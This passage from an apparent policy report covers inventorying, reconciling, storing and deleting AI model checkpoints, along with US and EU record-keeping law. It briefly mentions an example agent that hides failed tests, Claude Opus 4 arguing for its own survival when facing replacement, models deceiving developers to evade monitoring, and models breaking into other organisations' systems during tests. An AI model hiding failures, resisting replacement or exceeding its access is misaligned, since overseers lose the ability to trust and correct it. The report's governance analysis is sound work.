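There are ten mismatches, two of them possible losses, but the nuclear balance equation would give a difference of −6, or about 0.6% of the expected total. A manager who saw only that figure might conclude that the records were slightly behind and nothing was missing. If eight files had been missing instead of two, the difference would have been zero and the register would have looked correct.

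A surplus of plutonium in a tank can offset a shortfall because one gram is much like another, but an extra half-trained checkpoint doesn't make up for a missing helpful-only model. The developer should therefore report missing and unregistered items separately, as in "2 missing, 8 unregistered", and aim for zero of each. Measurement error can't explain a discrepancy, since a hash either matches or doesn't.

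The investigation could go like this. One of the missing files is among the eight unregistered ones. An engineer converted it to another format, which changed its hash, and then deleted the original. The other missing file was a routine save on a disk that failed. Five of the unregistered files came from a run that a researcher started with a private script, and another is a quantised copy that nobody recorded.

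The remaining file is a merge of release candidate A and a helpful-only model, and no one admits to having made it. It may have come from an innocent experiment, but it is the only one of the ten mismatches that the security team should still worry about, and no one could have inferred it from the figure of −6.

The developer then corrects its records by linking the converted file to the original, adding seven new records and closing the record of the lost file. The next quarter begins with 1,025 + 7 − 1 = 1,031 registered files. The developer should also keep the list of mismatches, for the same reason that a nuclear plant keeps its past differences. If the private script produces more unregistered files next quarter, the developer needs to fix the script rather than go on correcting the register.

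### One entry can have many copies

The count of 1,031 covers distinct files. Exact copies share a hash and are counted once, so the number of copies could be several times higher. A developer needs one entry for each model and a separate list of its copies. The list should give each copy's location, its purpose, the person responsible for it and the date by which it should be deleted.

| Version | Main storage | Backups | Serving clusters | Partners | Copies recorded | Copies found |
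|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release candidate A | 1 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| A helpful-only model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Long-running agent | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A search that only counted distinct hashes would have found nothing wrong with these three models, because all their hashes are in the register. The third copy of the helpful-only model might be on a research server that dozens of people can access.

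The developer has to decide what counts as a copy. Storage systems often duplicate data automatically so that a broken disk doesn't destroy it. If the same access controls protect all the duplicates, it seems reasonable to count them as one copy. Weights that a serving machine has loaded into memory disappear when the job stops, so the record of running jobs can cover them. But a saved image of that machine's memory could preserve the weights for years, so that record isn't enough to cover it.

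Backups are easy to overlook. A system that backs up a researcher's whole disk also copies any checkpoint on it, and may keep that copy long after the researcher deletes the original. When staff record a deletion, they should therefore close each copy's line separately and leave the checkpoint's entry open until every line is closed.

The developer usually can't search a partner's computers. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models to anyone except Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Even one partner can have many data centres. The developer could require the partner to run its own search and return a list of hashes and locations, then compare that list with the developer's records of what it sent. Similarly, under US nuclear rules, the government's database calculates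 each plant's expected balance from reported transfers, and the plant has to resolve any discrepancy.

A leak in early 2024 showed why copies held by others matter. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a model circulating online was a quantised version of one of its older models, and said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral could have accounted for every file on its own machines and still not known about the leak.

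### RAND's advice on copies, and what followed

Much of the current advice on copies goes back to RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which drew on interviews with about 30 experts. The report sets out five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. It also explains that stray copies matter so much because a thief can take a less secure copy, however well the company protects the rest.

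At the second level, which is meant to stop most professional but opportunistic attackers, RAND calls for keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. It accepts that researchers may still make untracked copies on other servers, so the company must either prevent copies that break its security rules or regularly search its network for them. At the third level, which also covers malicious employees, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places and staff can't simply make another copy.

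The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the first two levels, so searching for stray copies is among RAND's less controversial recommendations. They disagreed more about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought this reduction was unnecessary or impractical.

The EU has since adopted a similar approach. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, makes "accountability over all copies" of unreleased weights an explicit objective, which companies are to achieve with an internal registry of devices and locations. The chapter also calls for alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has confirmed in *The General-Purpose AI Code of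 Practice* (2025) that it is an adequate way to comply with the law.

There is less evidence about what companies do in practice. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the five levels to the ideas and methods behind a model, which are harder to protect because they are spread among many people and documents. It suggests most frontier developers may already follow the basic measures at its lower levels. This is mildly encouraging about their general security, but only weak evidence that they search for stray copies of weights.

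### Why a perfect count can't rule out theft

The comparison with nuclear material fails on the most important point, because copying a checkpoint leaves the original intact. When someone steals 2 kg of plutonium, the stock shrinks by 2 kg, so a careful enough measurement will reveal the loss. After a checkpoint is copied, the company could search again and find every file in the register, with every hash matching, while the thief still had a working model.

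Pathogens fall between nuclear material and model weights. A thief who takes a whole vial leaves a gap in the inventory, but one who takes a drop and grows more may not. This is one reason laboratories put so much effort into approving people and logging who enters a room. The IAEA's agreements describe accounting as the fundamental safeguard, with seals and cameras as important additions. For model weights, access controls and monitoring of data transfers should probably be the main defences against theft, with accounting in the supporting role.

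Reconciliation still helps prevent theft by finding badly protected copies before an intruder does. After a break-in, the security team can use it to identify which models were on the affected machines. It can also expose preparations for a theft, such as a new quantised copy that would be quicker to send out of the company. But a clean result means only that the company can account for the files it could search.

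To detect copying, a company has to measure how much data leaves storage, and the nuclear approach to measurement error also helps here. Suppose machines in a cluster load a one-terabyte model 40 times in a day. The storage system should send out 40 terabytes, but failed and repeated loads make the total vary. If the standard error is two terabytes, an alarm set at three standard errors would allow an excess of up to six terabytes, so a thief could copy the entire model without setting it off.

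Measuring at the company's outer boundary works much better. A million text answers of four kilobytes each total only four gigabytes, so an additional terabyte would be hard to miss. The company could also limit how fast data leaves. At one gigabyte per hour, a one-terabyte model would take about six weeks to steal, and a 4-bit copy of it about ten days. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others said they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use. A limit on network traffic would also not stop somebody from walking out with a disk.

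If the logs show an unexplained transfer large enough to contain a model, finding the original file intact should not reassure anyone. The developer should add a line to the entry's list of copies, with the location "unknown", and keep it there until investigators can explain where the data went.

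## Deciding which checkpoints to keep and which to delete

By deleting a checkpoint, a developer limits how long its own copies are exposed to theft, though it can't remove a copy that has already been stolen. In the quarter described above, the developer of the example family deleted 1,400 checkpoints. Deletion is nearly always final, because training a model again produces different weights.

### What old checkpoints are good for

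Ordinary checkpoints are most useful for investigating incidents. Suppose staff discover that the long-running agent hides failed tests, and that the last of the 50 checkpoints from its training run does this too. If the behavior persisted once it appeared, evaluators can check the 25th checkpoint, then the 12th or the 37th, and keep halving the range. After about six checks, they would know the first affected checkpoint and could look up which tasks the agent was training on just before it. If they had only the last checkpoint, they could not tell when the behavior began.

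Keeping old models also lets evaluators retest them when a test changes. Anthropic could compare Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on the new version of its virology test only because it still had both models. A developer that measures each version against the last fully assessed one should keep that earlier version for as long as anyone uses its descendants. Otherwise, the next time a test changes, the developer will have no baseline score on the new version.

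Sometimes a developer must keep a checkpoint because of a legal hold, which is an instruction to preserve evidence for a lawsuit or an investigation. If a customer sues over something a model did, the model's weights may be evidence.

### What deletion achieves

Deleting a checkpoint prevents its theft or misuse, but achieves little if a closely related one remains. If the developer deletes the second-to-last pretraining checkpoint and keeps the base model, a thief can take the base model instead. A helpful-only model costs little to recreate from the base model. Deleting it would still stop an engineer who wanted a convenient source of training data and hinder a thief without the skill or hardware to retrain a model, but it would do little against a capable state.

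Deletion helps most when it removes the last remaining model with a dangerous ability or a copy stored in a badly protected place. Keeping fewer files also makes storage easier to search and leaves fewer machines to guard.

### The price of keeping everything

Suppose each full-size model in the example family has a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each. One checkpoint takes 2 terabytes, and the 2,100 checkpoints from pretraining and post-training take 4.2 petabytes, or about 3.9 million gibibytes (2³⁰ bytes each). Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in one region at $0.000027397 per gibibyte-hour, or about two cents per gibibyte per month. At that rate, keeping one copy of all 2,100 checkpoints would cost about $78,000 a month.

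A checkpoint that engineers can resume training from is much larger than one that holds only the weights, because it also contains the state of the optimizer, the part of the training software that calculates how much to change each weight. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. If the software stores each average in four bytes, along with a more precise four-byte copy of the weight, the state adds 12 bytes per weight to the original two. The checkpoint then takes 14 terabytes instead of 2. Some developers store these numbers less precisely, which would save some of that space.

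| What the developer saves | Total size | Standard storage, per year | Archive storage, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 4.2 PB | $940,000 | $56,000 |
| Weights, plus optimizer state for one checkpoint in ten | 6.7 PB | $1.5 million | $90,000 |
| Weights and optimizer state for every checkpoint | 29.4 PB | $6.6 million | $390,000 |

Running or testing a model doesn't require the optimizer state, so a developer can delete most of it soon after a training run ends and keep the weights. This saves six-sevenths of the space. Storing the weights alone probably costs too little to matter much to a frontier developer, although the cost would matter for ten model families with several copies each.

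Archive storage is cheap because providers expect customers to read the data rarely. Rojas (2026), in *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month*, reports that Amazon's cheapest tier costs $0.00099 per gigabyte each month, but that reading the data back once costs as much as 20 months of storage. Google charges $0.05 per gibibyte to read from its archive, and bills for a full year even if the customer deletes the data sooner. At Google's rate, retrieving one 2-terabyte checkpoint for an investigation would cost only about $93.

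Reading all of them would cost about $196,000. Hashing every archived file in each quarterly search would cost the developer about $780,000 a year in retrieval and cancel most of the saving. This is another reason to recount a locked archive only occasionally.

These prices may rise. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported in September that hard drives and solid-state drives had both doubled in price. The storage company NetApp raised prices on its hard-drive systems by up to 40% at the end of October, according to *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026). Even if cloud rates doubled too, storing the weights would cost under $2 million a year.

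### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly and every model "deployed for significant internal use moving forward". It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will also interview it about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and keep the transcripts with the weights, but it has not promised to act on those preferences.

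Anthropic has several reasons for keeping retired models. Some users value a particular model even when a better one is available, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Another reason is safety. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and it behaved in worrying ways when it had no ethical way to do so. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less threatening if it doesn't involve permanent loss.

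The last reason for preserving models, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that they might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Nobody knows whether they do, but the argument doesn't require an answer, because a company that keeps the weights can change its mind later. However, if a model's interests depend on its weights, it is unclear whether a checkpoint from partway through training has interests of its own, and storing a model without running it may do nothing for the model.

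Anthropic listed no exceptions, but the promise leaves out most of the files that a register would contain, including nearly all of the 2,125 files in the example family. It would cover that family's public release candidate and probably the agent, if enough staff use it. A helpful-only model that 14 staff ran for a six-week trial might or might not count, because Anthropic did not define "significant". The words "moving forward" also leave it unclear whether the promise covers internal models that the company had stopped using before November 2025.

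In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but objects that it lasts only as long as the company. The objection seems right. Anthropic could arrange for somebody else to take over the weights if it failed, and a register would make the handover easier, since the new custodian would need to know which files were dangerous and how to store them.

Anthropic has since done more for Claude Opus 3 only. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of claude.ai and, on request, to developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It also gave the model a newsletter after the model asked in its interview for somewhere to share its thoughts. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, because the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number.

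No other frontier developer appears to have made a comparable promise. Companies that publish their weights, as DeepSeek does, get much the same result without one because anyone can keep a copy, which also means the companies can no longer delete the model.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes required companies to delete models because of the data used to train them. The best-known case is its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with those customers' biometric information, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

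Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. Under earlier settlements, Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both companies could keep what they had built from the data.

The FTC took the same approach in later cases as it had in Everalbum. In March 2022 a court approved the FTC's settlement over Kurbo, a children's weight-loss app from WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The order, quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), gave the companies 90 days to destroy work product based "in whole or in part" on data they had illegally collected from children, repeating the wording used in Everalbum. In 2023 the FTC proposed that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete algorithms developed from its face-recognition images and tell third parties to do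 the same.

The FTC may be losing interest in deletion as a remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", but still available. Recent settlements with Disney and the dating site OkCupid did not require deletion.

The OkCupid case still ended with a deletion. In 2014 the site gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that in April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on it. It is unknown whether models derived from the deleted ones survive elsewhere.

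Without lineage records, a developer could hardly swear to such a statement honestly. Suppose an order covers a dataset that the example family's pretraining run first used just after its 60th checkpoint. The order would cover the 40 later pretraining checkpoints, all 2,000 post-training checkpoints and the five quantised copies, but not the first 60 checkpoints. The 20 distilled checkpoints were not trained on the dataset directly, but they were distilled from a model that was, and "in whole or in part" seems broad enough to include them. The order would therefore cover 2,065 of the 2,125 files.

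Suppose a developer saves 100 evenly spaced checkpoints during pretraining, then finds a problem with a dataset that the run first used after the 60th. The developer could restart from the 60th checkpoint and avoid repeating the first 60% of pretraining, but only if it had kept that checkpoint with its optimizer state and recorded when the run first used each dataset. If the run record listed the datasets without that order, the developer could not show that any of the 100 checkpoints was saved before the run used the problem dataset.

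A deletion order can also conflict with a legal hold. The Everalbum order let the company keep material that another legal duty required it to retain, if it described the material and the duty to the FTC. Once the duty ended, the company had 30 days to delete the material and swear a second statement. A register could give such models a status that blocks all use but preserves the file.

### Rules for keeping and deleting

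A simple rule could handle most routine saves. Sixty days after a post-training run ends, the developer would keep 15 of the run's 50 checkpoints: the last one, any that staff have tested or built on, and an evenly spaced selection of the rest. Across 40 runs, the developer would delete 1,400 checkpoints and keep 600. Investigators could still date a change in behaviour to within three or four saves, which would usually be enough.

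The developer would keep all released models indefinitely, and would keep each fully assessed version for as long as anyone uses a model descended from it. It would keep other tier 1 versions, such as helpful-only models, only if someone justified keeping them again at each quarterly review. These periods are guesses, since no developer has published results from using such rules.

The deletion itself could take five steps.

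1. The owner proposes the deletion, giving the reason and the hashes of the files. Software can propose routine saves in batches.
2. The legal department checks for holds while software searches the register for dependants. A model that started from the checkpoint doesn't need it any more, but an adapter can't run without it. An open incident also stops the deletion.
3. The owner approves the deletion of routine saves. For tier 1 and tier 2 versions the independent reviewer must approve too, because an employee who has misused a model may want to destroy the evidence. The serving system then blocks the model for two weeks, during which anyone can object.
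4. Engineers erase every copy on the entry's list, including backups, and destroy the encryption keys. They ask partners to erase theirs and confirm it.
5. The entry stays in the register permanently. It keeps the hash, lineage and test results, and gains a record of who approved the deletion and how engineers carried it out.

A developer can make every encrypted copy of a checkpoint unreadable by destroying the encryption key. This helps with copies that are hard to reach, such as those on old backup tapes. Each checkpoint needs a separate key, because destroying a shared key would make the other checkpoints unreadable too. The method doesn't affect copies that somebody decrypted earlier.

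Staff can also believe a checkpoint has been permanently deleted from cloud storage when it is still recoverable. Google Cloud's "soft delete" setting keeps deleted files recoverable for a time, and Google continues to bill for them. The checkpoint's registry entry should not read "deleted" until that time is over.

The law may require the developer to keep documents about the model for a fixed period, but the developer should keep the register entry regardless. If the abandoned helpful-only model's hash stayed in the register, the developer could immediately identify a forgotten copy found in a later search.

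### What a developer can prove about deletion

A developer can prove that a particular disk no longer holds a model. Perito and Tsudik described the method, called a proof of secure erasure, in 2010 for small embedded devices. An outside checker sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, followed by a secret key, and the device must return a code computed from the key and all the data. Because the key arrives last, the device can't compute the code as the data comes in, so it has to store all the data, which leaves no room for the old contents.

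The checker must know how much memory the device has and must prevent it from relying on another machine. Filling a 20-terabyte disk at one gigabyte per second would take about five and a half hours, so the method is feasible for a few disks but awkward for a data centre. Even a perfect result covers only the disks that the checker tested, and an employee might have another copy at home.

Nobody can prove that no copy of a deleted checkpoint remains. A search that finds no matching hash is decent evidence about the places it covered, but it would miss a copy converted to another format. Destroying an encryption key inside tamper-resistant hardware is also good evidence, if the key never left the hardware. Access logs can help by showing that nobody copied the file before its deletion. For everything else, outsiders have to rely on the company's word, which is presumably why the FTC wanted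 a statement whose signer could go to prison if it were false.

### Three decisions in the example family

The first candidate for deletion is the 20th checkpoint of run 31, an abandoned experiment. Nobody tested it or built on it, and it isn't part of the evenly spaced selection. Software adds it to the batch of 1,400, and its owner approves the batch after a quick look. The checkpoint is then deleted, but its minimal record remains. If investigators had been examining a fault in run 31, an incident hold would have kept all 50 of its checkpoints out of the batch.

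At the security team's review on 1 June 2026, the lead of the virology trial proposes deleting the trial's helpful-only model. The model is under no legal hold and nothing depends on it, but the trial's results are not final, and reviewers might want a test repeated. The lead and the security team agree to keep the model for that purpose until 1 September and block all other uses. They delete the other 49 checkpoints from run 7 sooner, because many of them would also comply with harmful requests.

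The search had found three copies of the model. Two were encrypted, so destroying the key deals with them. The third was an unencrypted copy on a research server, and engineers have to overwrite it. The permanent entry then gains these lines:

```yaml
status: deleted
deletion:
  proposed: 2026-06-01, lead of the virology trial
  reason: trial finished, no other approved use
  legal_holds: none (checked 2026-06-03 and 2026-09-01)
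  dependants: none
  kept_until: 2026-09-01, in case a test needed repeating
  approved_by: lead of the virology trial, security team
  blocked: 2026-09-01
  copies:
    - main storage: key destroyed 2026-09-15
    - backup: key destroyed 2026-09-15
    - research server: overwritten 2026-09-15
  search_after_deletion: no matching hash, 2026-09-20
  can_be_remade_from: base model (sha256:77a0...)
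```

The last line is a warning to the security team that the risk is lower but not gone. An engineer who looked for the model the following year would find its entry and the reason it was deleted, but not the weights.

Release candidate A became the public product. When the company retires it, a promise like Anthropic's would require keeping the weights, but not all 18 copies. Engineers can erase the 12 copies on serving clusters and ask partners to erase their three. That leaves the main copy and two backups, which the company can encrypt and move to locked archives in separate places. At Google's archive rate, storing all three would cost about $80 a year.

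## Records required in California, New York and the European Union

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most powerful models to write down how they assess and control the risks. A developer may have to keep documents about a model even after deleting one of its checkpoints. None of these laws requires a registry entry for every checkpoint, but a developer without a good list of its models might not notice when it had failed to meet a requirement, and would struggle to meet several of them.

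| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, which creates a presumption of systemic risk |
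| Purely internal use | Covered | Covered | Disputed |
| Who receives records | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office, on request |
| How long to keep them | Five years, for redacted text only | Same as California | Ten years, for technical documentation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

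### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The civil penalty and the duties about internal use apply only to large frontier developers.

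Most of the example family could count as frontier models, because the compute total includes later training as well as the original run. Suppose that pretraining used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, spread evenly over 100 checkpoints. The first 50 checkpoints would be at or below the threshold. The last 50 would be above it, as would all 2,000 post-training checkpoints and the five quantised copies. The distilled models would probably fall below it if they had small pretraining runs of their own. In total, 2,055 of the 2,125 files would be above the threshold. The law does not specify whether these are 2,055 models or many versions of one, but very little in it depends on the distinction.

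A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers storing a model as well as using one, so even an idle helpful-only model could pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. Kwon and Casper point out that "extensively" is undefined, so each company decides when internal use is heavy enough for a review.

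The law sets no minimum standard for the framework, but the company must follow whatever it publishes. If a company promised in its framework to keep a complete register of checkpoints, failing to keep one would be a violation, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise as little as possible.

Every three months, a large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. On a literal reading of the requirement, a company that made no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise. The summaries need not list the models the company considered, so an official reading one could not tell whether the company had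 left out a helpful-only variant.

The duty to retain documents under this provision applies only when a developer redacts what it publishes. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must then keep the unredacted information for five years. If it blacks out a paragraph about its storage clusters, for example, it must keep that paragraph. The duty does not cover test results that the company never published, lineage records or the quarterly summaries.

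Some records are required only when a developer releases a model. The developer must then publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If someone copied a helpful-only model and had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would not have to report the theft. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use, which a company with poor records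 might find hard to determine.

A register could also protect the developer. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that told the state it had no unprotected variants in use would have a much stronger claim to that exception if it had first checked a register for them.

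### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows California's law almost word for word on the framework, the release report and the five-year retention of redacted text. As in California, internal-use summaries are due every three months, but a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

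The amendments removed the strongest record-keeping duties in the original bill, which lawmakers had passed in June 2025. For as long as a model was deployed and for five years afterward, its developer would have had to keep the full safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, and records of tests and results detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Those records would have needed most of the test fields in a register entry, such as prompts, tools and settings. The final text requires only summaries of assessments and their results.

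The amendments also changed which models the bill covered. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The final version uses California's definition. The amended text also included California's internal-use summaries, which was a gain for oversight.

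New York, unlike California, requires large developers to register themselves, though not their models. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with its business names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. A checkpoint trained and stored entirely in Texas might therefore fall outside the law, but to argue this the company would need to know where it had developed, deployed and operated the model.

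The New York office can also adopt rules, including additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to ask for a list of internal models without a new law. California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, keep it current and give it to the AI Office on request. The code of practice is one voluntary way to comply. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* separates the documentation that all providers need from the additional items for models with systemic risk.

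The basic documentation describes the model's architecture, size, training process, data, compute and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the provider adds its evaluation methods and results, its adversarial testing, and any alignment work or fine-tuning. This is much more than either American law requires. But under the Commission's broad definition, nearly the whole example family counts as one model, so a single set of documents could cover more than 2,000 files. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model's release.

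The penalties are far larger too. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to fine providers and restrict their models since 2 August 2026. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026) explains that the July 2026 amendments postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, but the duties for general-purpose models already apply.

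### Model reports under the code of practice

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its rules. Companies that do not sign the code can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

A company that signs the code must send the AI Office a model report when it releases a model with systemic risk. Under Measure 7.1, the report must include several details that a register would hold: how the company developed the model, which versions of it are on the market or in use, and any differences in those versions' safeguards. Delaney and colleagues note that the code's definition of "use" includes use by the company itself. A report on release candidate A should therefore mention a helpful-only version that staff are using, but need not mention one that nobody has used since a trial ended.

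The report must also describe how the model has been used in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation" of models. The company can trace these uses by following the arrows forward in the lineage graph. If candidate A had generated training data for a later model, its report should include that. The long-running agent supplied transcripts for candidate B, but it has no report of its own if the company never releases it. The company might still mention the agent when describing candidate B's training data, depending on how much detail it gives.

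Kwon and Casper point out that detailed model reports are due when a company places a model on the market, while the main document for internal systems is the company's general safety framework. A framework explains a company's procedures but does not usually list the models the company has applied them to.

Companies must keep further documentation about the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. If a company never releases a model, the ten-year period never starts. Signatories must also record important risk decisions and the reasons for them, but they can keep this information in different places and compile it when the AI Office asks. That would allow them to keep the separate, unconnected lists that a register is meant to replace.

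The code's recitals give a good reason not to rely on this freedom. They say that information about the causes of a serious incident is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident. The code therefore says companies should document relevant information beforehand. Even so, the closest it comes to requiring a full inventory is the registry of storage locations.

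### Similarly safe models

The code reduces a company's obligations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The company can skip external evaluation of the model and the six-monthly update to its model report. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the company may also not have to publish a summary of that report.

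To qualify, the model should score no higher than the earlier one on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences. The company must also know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would likely increase the risk. In the example family, the 4-bit copy of candidate A would probably qualify if a test confirmed that it refused harmful requests as reliably as the original. A helpful-only model would not qualify, even if its test scores were very low, because it lacks the original's refusal training.

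This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive work, and it closely resembles the rules for carrying over test results in a register. Both require a comparison with a model that went through the full assessment. A company can't show that two models are similarly safe if it has lost the older one's results or no longer knows which safeguards were on during the tests.

### Whether the AI Act reaches purely internal models

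The AI Act does not explicitly say whether it covers a model that never leaves the company that developed it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a legal memorandum by Pistillo, who argues that the Act usually does.

Pistillo finds that the Act might apply to a developer in four situations: the developer puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU, it supplies a system for business use on the EU market (including in its own business), its European staff use the system, or people in the EU use the output of a system running elsewhere. All four concern AI systems, but the documentation duties fall on providers of general-purpose models, so being within the Act's scope does not prove that a company must document a particular internal model.

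The main objection is that the model rules apply when a company places a model on the market, and do not mention putting one into service. Pistillo replies that, under Recital 97 of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once the company builds it into a system that it puts into service. Most useful internal models would meet this condition, because staff connect them to tools and give them permissions.

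The best counterargument also comes from Recital 97, which exempts a company's own model from the model duties if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Frontier models generally fall into that category, so on balance the recital seems to support Pistillo. Recitals only help to interpret a law, though, and a court could give more weight to the words missing from the binding articles.

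Another difficulty is that Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, partly by comparison with EU chemicals law, which separates small-scale experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. Under this reading, a model with a flaw deliberately planted for researchers to study might be exempt, but the example family's agent would not be if it also helped engineers write the next commercial model. Pistillo acknowledges that the Commission could choose a broader reading that includes very large research projects.

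Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending when the company deploys the model internally. It could still cover a checkpoint that evaluators are testing, but the Act does not specify exactly which activities count.

By contrast, a Chinese legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that the Act's definitions, read together, suggest that the duties begin with release. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" refer to supplying a model. The article calls the result a structural loophole. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), published in the law and security publication *Lawfare*,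 argues instead that companies cannot assume their unreleased models are out of scope.

The question became practical over the summer, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such testing. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations but was still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Even if the Commission agrees, the companies could challenge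 it in court.

The dispute matters less for the example family than for some other models. Candidate A is already public, and the Commission's broad definition treats the family's helpful-only variants as the same model, so they are probably covered however a court rules on internal deployment. It is harder to tell whether a model with no related public models is covered. The internal research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release, and it is unclear how closely it was related to OpenAI's public models.

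A company would have good evidence for the research exemption if its register gave a model's purpose as a single research project and the access logs matched. Logs showing that staff had used the model for ordinary product work would undermine its claim to the exemption.

### How OpenAI reads its duties

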